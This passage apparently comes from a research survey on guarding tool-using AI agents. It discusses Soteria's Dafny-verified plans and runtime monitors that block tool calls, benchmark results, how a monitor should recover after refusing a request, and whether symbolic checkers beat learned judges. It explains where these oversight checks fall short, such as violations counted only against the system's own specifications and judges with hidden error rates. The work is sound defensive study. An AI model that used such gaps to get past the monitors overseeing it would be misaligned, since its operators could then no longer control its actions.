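*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found that blocking tool calls can raise safe success if the agent has a plan to return to. In this system, a model writes a plan with branches before the agent calls any tools. Dafny then checks that every call in the plan meets its tool's conditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. For example, Dafny rejects a plan that cancels a flight booking without checking whether the customer has already flown. While the agent works, a monitor checks each call. If it blocks one, the agent sees which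 steps of the plan remain. The plan can also require later steps, such as reading a file back after writing it, which a check on single calls can't enforce.

With Claude Opus 4.6, safe success on the airline tasks of *τ²-Bench* was 88.0% with Soteria and 52.0% without any guard. On the retail tasks, it was 90.4% with Soteria and 46.5% without. He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks with two smaller models. The monitor raised safe success from 50% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% with Gemini 3 Flash, whereas a verifier tax would have lowered it.

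Soteria recorded no violations, but as with LEANGUARD, violations were counted against its own specifications, which He and colleagues corrected while auditing the results. It also cost more, at about $0.80 per airline task instead of $0.32, because the model writes a new plan each time the customer replies. On a set of long computer tasks, Opus 4.6 completed 18.6% with Soteria. Without a guard it completed 30.2%, but it completed only 11.6% of the tasks safely.

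The monitor also has to recover after it blocks a request. Ferrando distinguishes an attempt from its effect. Suppose the shop's monitor checks the rule "the agent never requests an unconfirmed refund". Blocking such a request doesn't undo it, so the rule stays broken and the monitor will block every later refund, including those that customers have confirmed. It would be better to check whether the current request is allowed, given the refunds that went through. Clearing the monitor's memory after each refusal would be a mistake, because that could also erase a customer's confirmation.

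A refused message needs a different remedy, and Koomullil proposes sending the largest part of the answer that passes the checks and logging the rest. This suits an answer made of separate facts, but leaving something out can mislead. If the agent writes to Silva, "You can get a refund of $989.70, but only to your gift card," and the checker removes the second half, the remaining sentence is true but misleading.

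### Symbolic checkers or learned judges?

In *Position*, Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue that certified answers need a symbolic verifier, a program that applies explicit rules, when people can state the constraints exactly, checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and violations have serious consequences. Their main example is Sudoku, where a short program can check a finished grid almost instantly. SATNet, a neural network that learned to solve Sudoku, got 98.3% of puzzles right when they resembled its training data but 3.2% when they started with fewer digits. A stronger network, AKOrN, still failed on about 10.5% of the harder puzzles after generating 4,096 candidate solutions for each.

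Their central argument is that a symbolic check settles each individual output. A judge that is right 99.9% of the time may still be wrong about the refund it is checking, and its accuracy doesn't reveal which refunds it gets wrong.

Someone who thinks strong learned judges are enough could reply that the Sudoku networks are small and specialized, and that today's leading models are far more capable. A judge can also apply rules that nobody knows how to formalize. In VeriGuard's tests, a model judge given the same policy stopped every attack, as did the verified code. Symbolic guarantees are also conditional. NeurASP, which Kong and colleagues present as an example to follow, reads digits from images with a neural network and solves the puzzle with a logic program. Its solutions always obey the rules, but if the network misreads a digit, the program solves the wrong puzzle.

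Kong and colleagues say a purely neural system would refute them if it broke the constraints in fewer than 1% of cases on puzzles unlike its training data. This test doesn't fit their main argument, which would apply equally to an error rate of 0.9% or 0.001%. A shop needs to know whether it can tolerate the errors. At 0.9%, a shop with 10,000 refunds a month would get about 90 wrong.

He and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same tasks. With Opus 4.6, 82.0% of airline conversations had no violations, both when a model judged each action and when there was no guard. In retail, the figure was 86.8% with the judge and 87.7% without a guard. He and colleagues set the models to low reasoning effort where they could, and Soteria's specifications defined what counted as a violation, so these results don't show how well the strongest possible judge would do.

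For the amount rule, all three of Kong and colleagues' conditions hold, and comparing two numbers takes almost no time, so a judge has no advantage. For misleading messages, the shop can't state the constraint exactly, so Kong and colleagues' argument doesn't apply, and the shop has to rely on a judge with a measured error rate. The shop could also let a judge veto refunds that the program allows. The amount rule would still hold, because every refund would still have to pass the program's check, and the judge might catch a problem the rules don't cover.
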